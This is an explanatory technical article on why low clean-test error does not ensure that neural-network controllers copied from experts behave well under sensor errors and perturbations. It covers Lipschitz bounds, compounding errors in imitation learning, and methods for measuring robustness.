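# Why accuracy on clean test data does not guarantee that a learned controller behaves correctly under perturbed inputs

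## Learned controllers, test error and perturbed inputs

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A car's cruise control, for example, reads the speed and sets the throttle. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois compare two ways of doing this. In open-loop control, an engineer works out in advance the throttle angle that should give the desired speed and leaves it there. The car then slows on a hill or with more passengers, because the engineer didn't know the slope or the mass beforehand. In closed-loop control, the controller repeatedly compares the measured speed with the desired speed and corrects the throttle. The loop is closed because each command changes the speed that the controller reads next.

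Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop in a general form:

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,w_k),\qquad y_k=h(x_k,v_k),\qquad u_k=\pi(y_k).$$

Here $k$ counts time steps, $x$ is the state of the machine (such as its position and speed), $u$ is the command, $y$ is the measurement, $w$ is any outside disturbance, $v$ is the sensor error and the function $\pi$ is the controller. In older designs an engineer writes $\pi$ by hand. A learned controller is a $\pi$ that a computer fits to data, usually as a neural network, which is a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions with adjustable weights. If its output is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle or a torque, and the fitting minimises prediction error, the controller is called regression-based.

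### Why engineers fit a function

Engineers often use learned controllers for speed. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the machine to forecast the effect of a sequence of commands. At every time step, it solves an optimisation problem to find the sequence that minimises an objective function while keeping the machine within its limits. It applies only the first command, then measures and solves again.

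Model predictive control (MPC) takes time to compute each command. Turan and Jäschke (2024), in *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems*, point out that the delay between measurement and command reduces performance and, if long enough, can destabilise the system. For linear models, an engineer can compute the control law beforehand and store it in pieces, but the computation needed to use the stored law grows exponentially with the number of states and the length of the forecast. A fitted network takes little computation to evaluate and, as Schoellig and colleagues note, takes the same time at every step. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats a network as a candidate replacement wherever MPC controls the machine well enough and its only drawback is computing time.

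Engineers usually train such a network by imitation learning. They collect inputs together with the commands that an expert gave for them, and fit a function that reproduces those commands. The expert may be a human, an algorithm or a larger network. An algorithm is convenient because engineers can run it on as many inputs as they like. In power electronics, according to *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026), the fitted networks most often have only one or two hidden layers, since the aim is to compute as little as possible.

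In other systems, the obstacle is memory. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses a table that scores five pieces of advice (no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side) for millions of encounter geometries. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started with a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Even after they reduced it by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics required less than about 120 megabytes. Their neural network needed 2.4 megabytes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the tables' size as a serious obstacle to using the system on drones.

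Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at NVIDIA to predict a human driver's steering command from a front camera image, using about 72 hours of recorded driving. Recordings of good driving were not enough on their own, because they contain few examples of recovery from a mistake, and a car steered by the network would slowly drift off the road. The team therefore added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, each labelled with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

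### Test error, and what an open-loop test leaves out

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the mean squared error between the fitted commands $\hat u$ and the expert's commands $u^*$ over $N$ recorded inputs:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\hat u(y_i)-u^*(y_i)\right\|^2 .$$

A network can fit its training data closely and do badly elsewhere, so engineers set some data aside and measure the error on it after training. The clean test error is the average difference, over these undisturbed inputs, between the network's command and the command it was trained to reproduce. The maximum error is the largest such difference. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) reports both for 66,060 test points. An error of one unit at a single test point raises the mean by only about 0.000015 but makes the maximum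 at least one unit. Neither measure includes errors at inputs outside the test set.

Both numbers come from an open-loop test, a comparison on recorded inputs in which the controller's commands do not affect its next input. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator in which they do. It passes a frame of recorded video to the network, feeds the network's steering command into a model of the vehicle, and then alters the next frame to show the view from the vehicle's new position. When the simulated car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts a human intervention and puts the car back. A steering error in the open-loop test only contributes to an average, but in the simulator it moves the car, so the next image is one that the human driver never saw.

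Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, say this feedback is why a copied controller's errors can grow in use. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues found that some networks with high test accuracy failed to stabilise the system they were trained to control.

### Four ways an input can change

Clean test data also leave out sensor errors. Input errors come in several forms, and the form determines which guarantees about the controller are possible.

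| Perturbation | Example | Is its size bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A speed reading jitters around the true value | Not under the usual bell-curve model; yes if the engineer assumes a largest value |
| Constant offset | A camera sits one degree off its mounting | Yes, once a calibration tolerance fixes the largest offset |
| Deliberately chosen worst-case change | An attacker, or a search algorithm, picks the most damaging change within a limit | Yes, by definition |
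| Shift in operating conditions | Fog, worn tyres, a heavier load | In general no |

Noise and offset of the same size have different effects. Noise that is too high at one moment and too low at the next largely cancels out in a heavy machine, but an offset never does. For example, a cruise control whose sensor reads 3 km/h low holds the car about 3 km/h too fast for the whole journey. Turan and Jäschke allow for both by adding a term for noise or bias to each measurement. During training, they hold that term constant along each simulated run. Their controller has no memory, so it cannot learn to recognise the offset and subtract it.

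Worst-case changes matter even where nobody expects an attacker. *Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) puts random measurement noise and optimised attacks in one bounded set of changes to the state. A controller that tolerates the most damaging change in that set also tolerates all the others, whatever their cause. Such a set is called a perturbation set, and one example is every sensor offset up to a given size. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning unless the perturbation set is specified.

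Shifts in operating conditions do not fit this scheme well. Fog changes nearly every pixel, so a limit on pixel changes wide enough to include fog would also include images that no camera will produce. Engineers usually set limits for such shifts in physical terms (visibility, speed, load) by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which they consider the system fit to operate.

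### Sensitivity, Lipschitz constants and stability

The sensitivity of a controller is how much its command changes for a given change of input. For a measurement $y$ and a perturbation $\delta$ it is

$$\left\|\pi(y+\delta)-\pi(y)\right\| .$$

The local Lipschitz constant describes a whole region of inputs $Y$ by its steepest case, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the region:

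$$L_Y=\sup_{a,b\in Y,\;a\neq b}\frac{\|\pi(a)-\pi(b)\|}{\|a-b\|}.$$

If $L_Y$ is 4 degrees of steering per metre, a position error of 10 centimetres can change the steering by at most 0.4 degrees, as long as the true and false readings both lie in $Y$. The choice of $Y$ matters because, as Nguyen and Raff (2018) observe in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, a single constant for all inputs must accommodate the steepest part of the function, so it bounds the flatter parts only loosely. Computing the constant for a neural network, or proving an upper limit on it, requires specialised methods.

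Stability belongs to the closed loop and not to the controller alone. It means that the loop returns to its target state after a disturbance, or stays near it. Schoellig and colleagues give a version that covers lasting disturbances, called input-to-state stability:

$$\|x_k-\bar x\|\;\le\;\beta\big(\|x_0-\bar x\|,\,k\big)+\gamma\Big(\sup_{0\le j<k}\|w_j\|\Big).$$

The left side is the distance from the target $\bar x$ at step $k$. The term $\beta$ depends on where the machine started and shrinks to zero over time. The term $\gamma$ grows with the largest disturbance so far, and is zero when there is none. A wrong command affects the machine much as an outside push does, so Alsmeier and colleagues analyse a copied controller as the original plus a bounded disturbance of its command. Sensor errors can be treated the same way. A reading that is wrong by $\|v\|$ changes the command by at most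 $L_Y\|v\|$, and $\gamma$ then limits how far the machine can stray as a result.

### No label to flip

Much of the research on perturbed inputs concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier fails when a small perturbation changes its label, for example from "stop sign" to something else. Nguyen and Raff explain that this definition does not carry over to regression, because a regression's output must be expected to change somewhat with any change of input. A function with a constant output would be unaffected by perturbations, but it would be useless as a controller.

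Someone therefore has to decide how much change is too much, since regression, as *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) puts it, has no natural margins. For an attack on a steering network, *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) sets a threshold $\theta$ and counts the attack as successful when the output moves by at least that much. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, approach from the defender's side. They look for the largest radius $R$ such that

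$$|g(z+\delta)-g(z)|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every }\|\delta\|_2\le R,$$

where $z$ is the clean input, $\epsilon$ the tolerated change and $g$ a smoothed version of the fitted function: its value at an input is the average of the fitted function's outputs when random noise is added to that input. Neither $\theta$ nor $\epsilon$ can come from the network. Half a degree of steering may be nothing in a car park and a good deal at motorway speed.

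Control poses a further difficulty of its own, which is that too little sensitivity to the input can also be harmful. The command should change if the car really is 20 centimetres left of centre, but not if the camera wrongly shows it there. A controller that receives one reading and keeps no memory cannot distinguish these cases, so making it ignore the false reading would also make it ignore the real deviation.

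ACAS Xu has features of both kinds of output. Its network predicts numerical scores, but the aircraft follows the advice with the highest score, so a decision can flip. When Julian and colleagues trained the network with ordinary mean squared error, the scores were accurate, yet on undisturbed inputs it gave the same turning advice as the table only 72–74% of the time. The best and second-best scores were often so close that a small numerical error reversed their order. A loss function that penalised such reversals more heavily raised this agreement to 90–94%.

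### Equal error, different controllers

If two learned controllers have the same error on clean test data, how much can their responses differ over a specified set of perturbations, and when does that difference take the machine outside its tolerances?

In a toy example, a car is $x$ metres from the lane centre and each command shifts it directly, so that $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$. The expert halves the distance at every step with $u=-0.5x$. Controller A copies the expert but adds a constant 6.4 millimetres, while controller B copies the expert but adds a fine ripple, $-0.01\sin(400x)$. On test inputs spread evenly across the lane, both differ from the expert by about 6.4 millimetres on average. If the position sensor is wrong by 5 millimetres, A's command changes by 2.5 millimetres and B's by as much as 19, because A's steepest slope is 0.5 and B's is 4.5.

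In the closed loop with a perfect sensor, A brings the car to rest 1.3 centimetres from the centre. From almost any starting point, B never brings the car to rest, because the ripple makes it overcorrect near the centre, and the car keeps jumping around within 2 centimetres of the target.

Whether that matters depends on the machine. It would never exceed the one-metre limit in the NVIDIA simulator, but it would make a cutting tool with a tolerance of a tenth of a millimetre useless, and an actuator that has to reverse at every step may wear out early. The consequences are more serious for machines that are unstable without control, such as a rocket or a balancing robot. Under closed-loop control, these machines converge to the target only from a limited set of starting states, called the region of attraction. If a command error pushes the machine out of that region, the controller may be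 unable to bring it back.

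## Mathematical results: what a small test error does and does not bound

A machine with a single state variable is enough to show how a small test error can mislead, and it keeps the arithmetic short. Let $x$ be the machine's distance from its target. Without control the distance grows by 20% at every time step, and the expert applies a correction proportional to it:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t,\qquad u^*_t=-0.7\,x_t .$$

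Under the expert, the distance halves at every step, because $1.2-0.7=0.5$.

### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose that the machine has two sensors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and that both read $x$ exactly throughout the recorded data. Consider a balanced and a lopsided controller:

$$u_{\text{bal}}=-0.35\,s_1-0.35\,s_2,\qquad u_{\text{lop}}=-10.35\,s_1+9.65\,s_2 .$$

On every recorded input both controllers output $-0.7x$, so both have zero test error. If $s_1$ develops an offset of 0.01, the balanced controller's command changes by 0.0035 and the machine comes to rest 0.007 from its target. The lopsided controller's command changes by 0.1035 and the machine comes to rest 0.207 away, about thirty times as far. More test data of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because the two commands differ by $10(s_2-s_1)$, which is zero whenever the sensors agree.

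Data in which the sensors disagree would reveal it. If each test reading carried independent noise of about 0.001, the root-mean-square error would be about 0.0005 for the balanced controller and 0.014 for the lopsided one. Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, prove a related result for linear systems. If the difference between the copy's gains and the expert's is a vector $\Delta$, and the inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the mean squared error is at least

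$$\Delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\Delta\;\ge\;\lambda_0\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the variance of the data in the direction where they vary least. If $\lambda_0$ is well above zero, a small error forces the copy's gains close to the expert's, and Xia and colleagues show that the copied loop then converges exponentially, however long it runs. With two sensors that always agree, $\lambda_0$ is zero and the guarantee disappears. Camera images are likely to be closer to this case than to the favourable one, since an image contains far more numbers than a car has ways of moving, and ordinary driving leaves most combinations of pixel values untried.

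### Equal average errors, different consequences

A copy can also go wrong inside the range of its data, as the lane-keeping controller with the ripple did. Its counterpart for this machine is

$$\hat u(x)=-0.7x+0.01\sin(200x).$$

If the test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square error is about 0.007. Near the target the ripple has a slope of 2, so the loop multiplies a small distance by $0.5+2=2.5$ at each step, which makes the target unstable. The distance stays bounded, however, because the ripple never exceeds 0.01. The next distance is therefore at most $0.5|x|+0.01$, and any excess over 0.02 at least halves at every step. A machine that starts very near the target moves away from it and eventually alternates between distances of about 0.0105 and 0.0139.

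Another copy matches the expert except on 0.005% of inputs, where its command is too large by 1. Its root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.00005}$, again about 0.007. A test on 10,000 random inputs misses all the faulty ones with probability $(1-0.00005)^{10{,}000}\approx0.61$, in which case the measured error is zero. An engineer would need about 60,000 random inputs to reduce that probability to 5%.

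The harm this fault does depends on where it lies. It does none at a state the machine never visits. The worst place is the target, where the faulty inputs would form an interval 0.0001 wide. The correct commands steer the machine into this interval, a faulty command sends it out to a distance of 1, and the cycle repeats every 16 steps.

### What a limit on the largest error gives

The ripple and the rare fault have the same average error, but their largest errors are 0.01 and 1. For this machine, a largest error of $e$ over all states limits the eventual distance from the target to $2e$. A similar limit holds for perturbed inputs. Let $e$ be the largest difference between copy and expert at any input that can occur, perturbed inputs included, and let $L$ be the expert's Lipschitz constant. If the true input is $x$ and the sensor delivers $x+d$, then

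$$\|\hat u(x+d)-u^*(x)\|\le\|\hat u(x+d)-u^*(x+d)\|+\|u^*(x+d)-u^*(x)\|\le e+L\|d\| .$$

The error $e$ accounts for imperfect copying, and $L\|d\|$ accounts for the expert's response to the false reading. With the ripple and a sensor offset of 0.01, the command is wrong by at most $0.01+0.7\times0.01=0.017$, and the machine ends up within 0.034 of its target.

The condition "perturbed inputs included" is hard to check. The lopsided controller has $e=0$ on clean data, but if the expert acts on the average of the two sensors, the controller differs from the expert by 0.1 at the reading with the faulty $s_1$. With $e=0.1$ the inequality allows a change of about 0.105, close to the actual 0.1035, but no clean test contains that reading. If the expert is a human driver, there may be no command to compare with, because nobody has shown the driver the corrupted image.

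Even if $e=0$ everywhere, the term $L\|d\|$ remains. If the expert had used the lopsided formula, an exact copy would also come to rest 0.207 from the target. A copy that responded less to the offset would have to differ from the expert somewhere, which is one way accuracy and robustness can conflict.

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove a counterpart of the $2e$ limit for nonlinear machines in continuous time. They assume that the machine converges exponentially to its target under the expert and that its equations of motion are smooth nearby. They define $\delta$ as the largest command error in a whole ball of radius $r$ around the target. The proof uses a Lyapunov function $W$, a measure of distance from the target that decreases along every path the expert steers. Under the expert, $W$ falls at a rate of at least $k_3\|x\|^2$. A command error of at most $\delta$ can add at most $k_4L_u\delta\|x\|$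 to its rate of change, where $k_4$ limits the slope of $W$ and $L_u$ measures how strongly commands affect the motion. Together,

$$\frac{dW}{dt}\le-k_3\|x\|^2+k_4L_u\,\delta\,\|x\| .$$

The right side is negative whenever $\|x\|>k_4L_u\delta/k_3$, so the machine approaches the target until its distance is roughly that size and then stays within a region whose size is proportional to $\delta$. Control engineers call this ultimate boundedness. The machine need not come to rest, as the ripple shows.

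The lemma applies only if the machine starts close enough to the target and $\delta$ is below a threshold proportional to $r$. A larger error could push the machine out of the ball, where nothing limits the copy's error.

### Estimating the largest error from samples

In practice an engineer knows only $\delta_N$, the largest error among $N$ test points. For independently drawn points, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues calculate the probability that $\delta_N$ falls short of the true maximum by more than $\epsilon$:

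$$\Pr(\delta>\delta_N+\epsilon)=F^N,\qquad F=\Pr\big(\delta-\|\hat u(x)-u^*(x)\|>\epsilon\big).$$

$F$ is the share of inputs at which the error is more than $\epsilon$ below its maximum. For the rare fault, $F$ is 0.99995, which gives the 0.61 above.

For a fixed $F$ this probability falls exponentially as $N$ grows, but $F$ approaches 1 as the number of state variables rises. Suppose the near-maximal errors occupy a tenth of the range of each variable. With two variables, that is 1% of the input space, and about 300 random points give a 95% chance that at least one lands there. The same chance takes about 3 million points with six variables, and about $3\times10^{64}$ with 64, the number in the simulated Burgers-type fluid equation where some of their accurate networks failed.

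Each test point also requires solving an optimal control problem, so Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues recommend searching for large errors by optimisation instead of sampling at random. The formula also assumes independent points, but theirs came from 400 trajectories, and neighbouring points on a trajectory tend to have similar errors. The test therefore probably covered less than its size suggests.

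They then combine the two lemmas to show that if $\delta_N$ is below the threshold for ultimate boundedness, the true maximum is also below it with probability $1-F^N$, where $\epsilon$ is the gap between $\delta_N$ and the threshold. An engineer can't compute this probability, because $F$ depends on the unknown maximum. But the result helps to explain qualitatively why one network can stabilise a machine and another with a similar test error can't.

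### How the final distance shrinks with the error

Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, improve the guarantee for copies of model predictive control on linear machines with limits on their states and commands. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network's output is piecewise linear, as the expert's is in this setting. The expert's command has a kink wherever a limit begins to take effect, so the smoothness assumption in the lemma of Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues can fail.

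Li and You use the predictive controller's optimal cost, $v(x)$, as the Lyapunov function. Under the expert, $v$ decreases by at least a fixed fraction at each step. Fabiani and Goulart's earlier analysis used a single Lipschitz constant for $v$, so a command error of $\delta$ could increase $v$ by up to a constant multiple of $\delta$. The decrease and increase balance when $v$ is proportional to $\delta$. Since $v$ grows like the square of the distance, the guaranteed final distance is proportional to $\sqrt\delta$.

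This is too pessimistic because $v$, like a parabola, is nearly flat at its lowest point. Li and You prove that its steepness is at most proportional to the distance from the target:

$$|v(x_1)-v(x_2)|\le c_0\max\{\|x_1\|,\|x_2\|\}\,\|x_1-x_2\| .$$

An error of $\delta$ then adds at most $c_4\|x\|\delta+c_5\delta^2$. The balance occurs when $v$ is proportional to $\delta^2$, so the final distance is proportional to $\delta$. If an engineer makes the copy 100 times more accurate, the guaranteed distance shrinks by a factor of 100, compared with 10 under the older argument. This difference is only in the guarantee, since the controller behaves the same whichever proof is used.

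Their theorem also gives a network size that guarantees sufficient accuracy, but this size is very conservative. For a mass that moves along a line, one choice of width and depth that satisfies the theorem has about $10^{15}$ parameters. Li and You then trained a network with 177 parameters for the same system and proved that its error over the whole operating region is at most about 0.0009, well below the permitted 0.0078. This guarantees that the system eventually stays within a set covering 1% of the region's area. All 60 simulated runs entered this set within nine steps and then continued to the target, although the guarantee does not cover reaching the target.

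Li and You show that the machine converges exactly to the target if the copy's error is at most $c\|x\|$, a limit that tightens near the target, and $c$ is small enough. In the one-variable example, $c$ must be below 0.5 because the loop multiplies the distance to the target by at most $0.5+c$. The ripple's error is tiny in absolute terms, but near the target it is about $2|x|$, four times what this condition allows.

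In one of their simulations, this let the network with the larger maximum error settle closer to the target. They trained pairs of networks of equal size to control a chain of oscillating masses with 12 state variables. One network in each pair was trained to the same error tolerance everywhere, and the other to a tolerance proportional to the distance from the target over much of the range. In one pair, the largest measured errors were 0.011 for the uniform network and 0.09 for the scaled one. Yet the scaled network brought the masses to rest within about 0.000008 of the target, while the uniform network left them about 0.0008 away. The scaled network had a slightly higher control cost on runs that began far from the target, so the better choice depends on how much of the time the machine operates far from its target.

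### Why errors can grow away from the expert's path

The limits above require a small error throughout a region, but a copy's test data usually come only from states that the expert visits. Suppose that all recordings of the one-variable machine have $|x|\le0.001$ because the expert holds it close to the target. The copy $\hat u=-0.1x$ then has a test error of at most 0.0006. But it multiplies the distance from the target by 1.1 at every step, so a distance of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps.

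Errors that build on each other in this way are called compounding errors. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) separates the deviation from the expert's path at time $t$ into two factors. One is the copy's error on the expert's path, and the other is a gain of

$$\frac{L_a}{\beta}\left(e^{\beta t}-1\right),$$

which depends on the machine's dynamics. This is an upper limit, and an upper limit alone leaves open whether a better learning algorithm could avoid the exponential growth.

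Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that under certain conditions no algorithm can. Their learner receives $n$ expert demonstrations of $H$ steps each, does not know the machine's dynamics, and cannot test actions on the machine or query the expert. The controller it learns must be smooth, must react only to the current state, and may include random noise only if the noise has the same distribution at every state. The other conditions are favourable, since the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially both under the expert and with no control.

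For certain families of such problems, a learner can bring the error on expert data down to about $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. On at least one machine in the family, though, the copy's extra cost in use is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit the copy's slope and curvature. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result covers every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including methods that don't try to minimise imitation error.

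Their proof rests on a pair of machines that look identical in the demonstrations. With the free parameter in their construction set to 0.4, each machine has two state variables, $p$ and $q$. In one of them $p$ follows

$$p_{t+1}=1.4\,p_t+0.6\,q_t+u_t,$$

and in the other the coefficient 1.4 becomes −0.9. The demonstrations that could tell them apart all start with $p=0$, and both experts keep it there with the command $-0.6q$. The learner can copy that command, but it never sees how the expert reacts when $p$ is not zero.

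Near the target, a smooth copy will behave like $-0.6q+ap$ for some gain $a$. This multiplies $p$ by $1.4+a$ at every step on one machine and by $-0.9+a$ on the other. To keep $p$ from growing, $a$ must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 on the first machine and between −0.1 and 1.9 on the second, so no value works for both. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, makes $p$ grow by 15% per step on either machine.

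Something must still push $p$ away from zero. In the full construction, other demonstrations begin in a separate region, where the learner has to estimate a nonlinear function from limited data. The estimation error moves $p$ by about $\epsilon_n$, and the growth starts from there. A sensor error could have the same effect.

Both machines would be stable if the controller did nothing. On the machine with the coefficient 1.4, the influence of $q$ on $p$ keeps $p$ bounded, and the command $-0.6q$ cancels that influence. A low test error therefore makes the copy unsafe on this pair of machines. A copy could avoid the danger by departing from the expert's commands on the demonstrated states, but its test error would then be large.

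A copy that outputs continuous commands almost never matches the expert exactly, whereas one that chooses from a fixed list, such as the next word or a chess move, can do so most of the time. Earlier theory shows that when a copy matches the expert this often, errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon.

### Machines that are unstable without control

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for machines that may be unstable without control. The extra cost can grow as $2^H\epsilon_n$, up to a constant, whatever kind of copy the learner produces, including one with memory, randomness or abrupt changes of command. The proof needs enough state variables to hide the dangerous directions from the learner, about 30 for a horizon of 20 steps, so it does not apply to the one-variable machine above.

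Xia and colleagues find exponential growth in a model of a plasma in which small waves in the electric field can grow. The expert controller cancels the field completely. The demonstrations contain only one wave, which the copy handles perfectly. The copy also applies a constant push of size $\epsilon$ to a second wave that is absent from the demonstrations, and this push is its entire error on them. In use, the second wave grows roughly as $\epsilon e^{0.257t}$ until it is large, so if the imitation error is ten times smaller, the wave reaches the same size only about nine units of time later. Xia and colleagues built this controller by hand, so the result shows that such a failure is possible with a small imitation error, but not how often training produces one.

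The same caution applies to the theorems of Simchowitz and colleagues, which concern the worst machine in a specially built family. These theorems also depend heavily on the assumption that the learner does not know the dynamics. If the dynamics are known, an engineer can in principle consider only copies that stabilise the machine. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a copy does this in the strong exponential sense, it performs worse than the expert by at most a constant times its error on expert data, and this constant does not grow with the horizon. Engineers who copy a model predictive controller already have a model of the machine, so the negative results apply more directly to copies of human drivers and robot operators.

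### Ways to avoid the growth

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that spread-out expert data remove the problem. At every step after the first, the expert's states must have a smooth probability density that spreads in every direction. The expert must also stabilise the machine, and both expert and copy must be smooth. If the error on expert data is then small enough, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the horizon, even if the machine is not stable on its own. The reason is similar to the one in the two-sensor example. When data surround each state on all sides, a smooth copy that matches the expert's commands must also match how those commands change with the state, which keeps the loop stable.

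Skilled experts rarely stray off course, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse a simple remedy. In some demonstrations, the engineer adds random noise to the expert's command before the machine executes it, but records the command without the noise. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, and the recording shows how the expert brings it back. They prove that this keeps the copy's error from growing exponentially on machines with smooth dynamics, even unstable ones, as long as the expert itself stabilises them. Some demonstrations must stay free of noise, because otherwise the recorded states drift from those of the undisturbed expert, and some error can remain however closely the copy fits the data.

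An engineer can also collect states from the copy's own runs and record what the expert would have done at each one. For the plasma, Xia and colleagues prove that an imitation error measured along the copy's own path bounds the instability, up to a factor that grows only polynomially over time. Measuring this error requires running the copy, at least in simulation, and an expert that can supply actions for states it would not have reached itself.

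The remaining ways to avoid this failure use a different kind of controller. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate them on a machine with one variable that follows $x_{t+1}=\pm\rho x_t+u_t$, where $\rho$ exceeds 1 and the learner does not know the sign. Any smooth, memoryless, non-random controller fails for one of the signs. A controller that alternates between the commands $-\rho x$ and $+\rho x$ brings the variable to zero within a few steps, because one of the two commands cancels the $\pm\rho x_t$ term. A controller with memory can determine the sign from the first step. Choosing between the two commands at random also succeeds eventually, although the state may first become large.

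They also ran experiments on the machine from their main theorem. As an ordinary network trained, its error on held-out expert data fell, but its performance in use got worse. Random commands did better in the long run than any learned controller, because this machine is stable when left alone. Diffusion policies, which generate a command by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than the ordinary network. They did better still when they executed several commands at a time without using new measurements (action chunking). These results come from a single machine designed to be hard to imitate, so they do not prove that richer controllers are safe in general.

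Zhang and colleagues prove that action chunking limits the deviation from the expert's path to at most a constant times the error on expert data, however long the run, if the machine is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough. Within a chunk, the machine's own stability damps the effect of a wrong command before the controller can react and make it worse. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the machine. Predicting several commands but executing only the first does not provide this protection.

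The guarantee does not extend to a machine that is unstable without feedback, such as $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$, because errors go uncorrected for several steps during each chunk. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller holds each commanded position. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a way to check for stability without training a controller: add an error to one action, replay the remaining actions unchanged, and classify the motion as stable if the resulting deviation shrinks and unstable if it grows.

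## How the sensitivity of a regression controller is measured

To use the limits above, an engineer has to find out how steeply a network's commands change with its input and how far they can move over a whole set of perturbed inputs. Different methods give very different numbers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) examines a 30-layer test network whose slope at one input was 0.0015, while the simplest proven upper bound on its slope was about $3\times10^{10}$. Both numbers are correct, but the first applies only at that input, while the upper bound holds for every input and may be far above the network's steepest slope.

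### What to settle before measuring

An engineer first has to decide which input changes to test, including whether all the sensors can be wrong at once and whether an error stays constant or can change at every time step. Including physically impossible changes makes a controller look worse than it is. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, attacked networks that predict where another vehicle will go from its recent path. They altered that vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, rather than its recorded positions, so a vehicle could have driven every altered path.

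The engineer also needs a norm, a rule that combines the changes in all inputs into one size. The maximum norm takes the largest single change, so the perturbation set is a box, which suits sensors that each have their own tolerance. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the set is a ball. The two norms differ greatly when there are many inputs. Zhang and Frank tested a network that estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit from 784 pixels, and certified it for Euclidean changes of up to 0.21 on average. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows one pixel to change by about a fifth of its range, but all 784 to change by only 0.0075 each, about two grey levels out of 255.

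Slopes measured in different norms are not comparable. Xu and Sivaranjani compute local Lipschitz constants over Euclidean balls, while *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) defines them over boxes.

Units cause a similar problem. Suppose that a steering controller reads its distance from the lane centre in metres and its heading in radians. A ball of radius 0.1 then treats 10 centimetres as equivalent to 5.7 degrees, for no good reason. If the engineer switches from metres to centimetres, the slope for distance falls by a factor of 100 although the controller is the same. The usual remedy is to divide each input by the largest error expected of its sensor:

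$$z_i=\frac{x_i}{s_i}.$$

If the slope is 4 degrees of steering per metre and the tolerance is 0.05 metres, an error equal to the full tolerance corresponds to a steering change of 0.2 degrees. For the heading sensor, with a slope of 60 degrees per radian and a tolerance of 0.01 radians, the corresponding change is 0.6 degrees. The heading sensor is therefore three times as important here.

Wang and colleagues scaled their noise and attacks to 10–15% of each variable's permitted range. For a cart that balances a pole, with limits of 2.4 metres on the cart's position and 12 degrees on the pole's angle, 10% means 24 centimetres and 1.2 degrees. An error of 24 centimetres would be very large for a position sensor on a short track, while an error of 1.2 degrees is not unusual for a cheap tilt sensor. Scaling by range is convenient, but errors of the same percentage are not necessarily equally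 likely for each variable.

Sometimes one kind of input is the accumulated effect of another. To compare noise on a vehicle's positions with noise on its accelerations, Schumann and colleagues used

$$\sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt3\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position noise, $H$ the number of past readings and $\Delta t$ the time between them. With ten readings a tenth of a second apart, 0.25 metres of position noise corresponds to about 1.4 metres per second squared.

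### Turning a number into a pass or fail

Since a continuous command has no label to flip, the engineer compares its largest change over the perturbation set $\Delta$ with a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$D(x)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\|\pi(x+\delta)-\pi(x)\|,\qquad\text{pass if }D(x)\le\epsilon .$$

An engineer can fix $\Delta$ and report $D$, or fix $\epsilon$ and report the largest perturbation for which the controller still passes. The share of inputs that pass can depend heavily on the perturbation radius, so reporting it at only one radius can make the same network look excellent or useless. Zhang and Frank set $\epsilon$ at 10 degrees and counted an image only if the network's estimate was also within 10 degrees of the true angle. At a radius of 0.15, 95% of the images passed, compared with 54% at 0.20 and 5% at 0.25.

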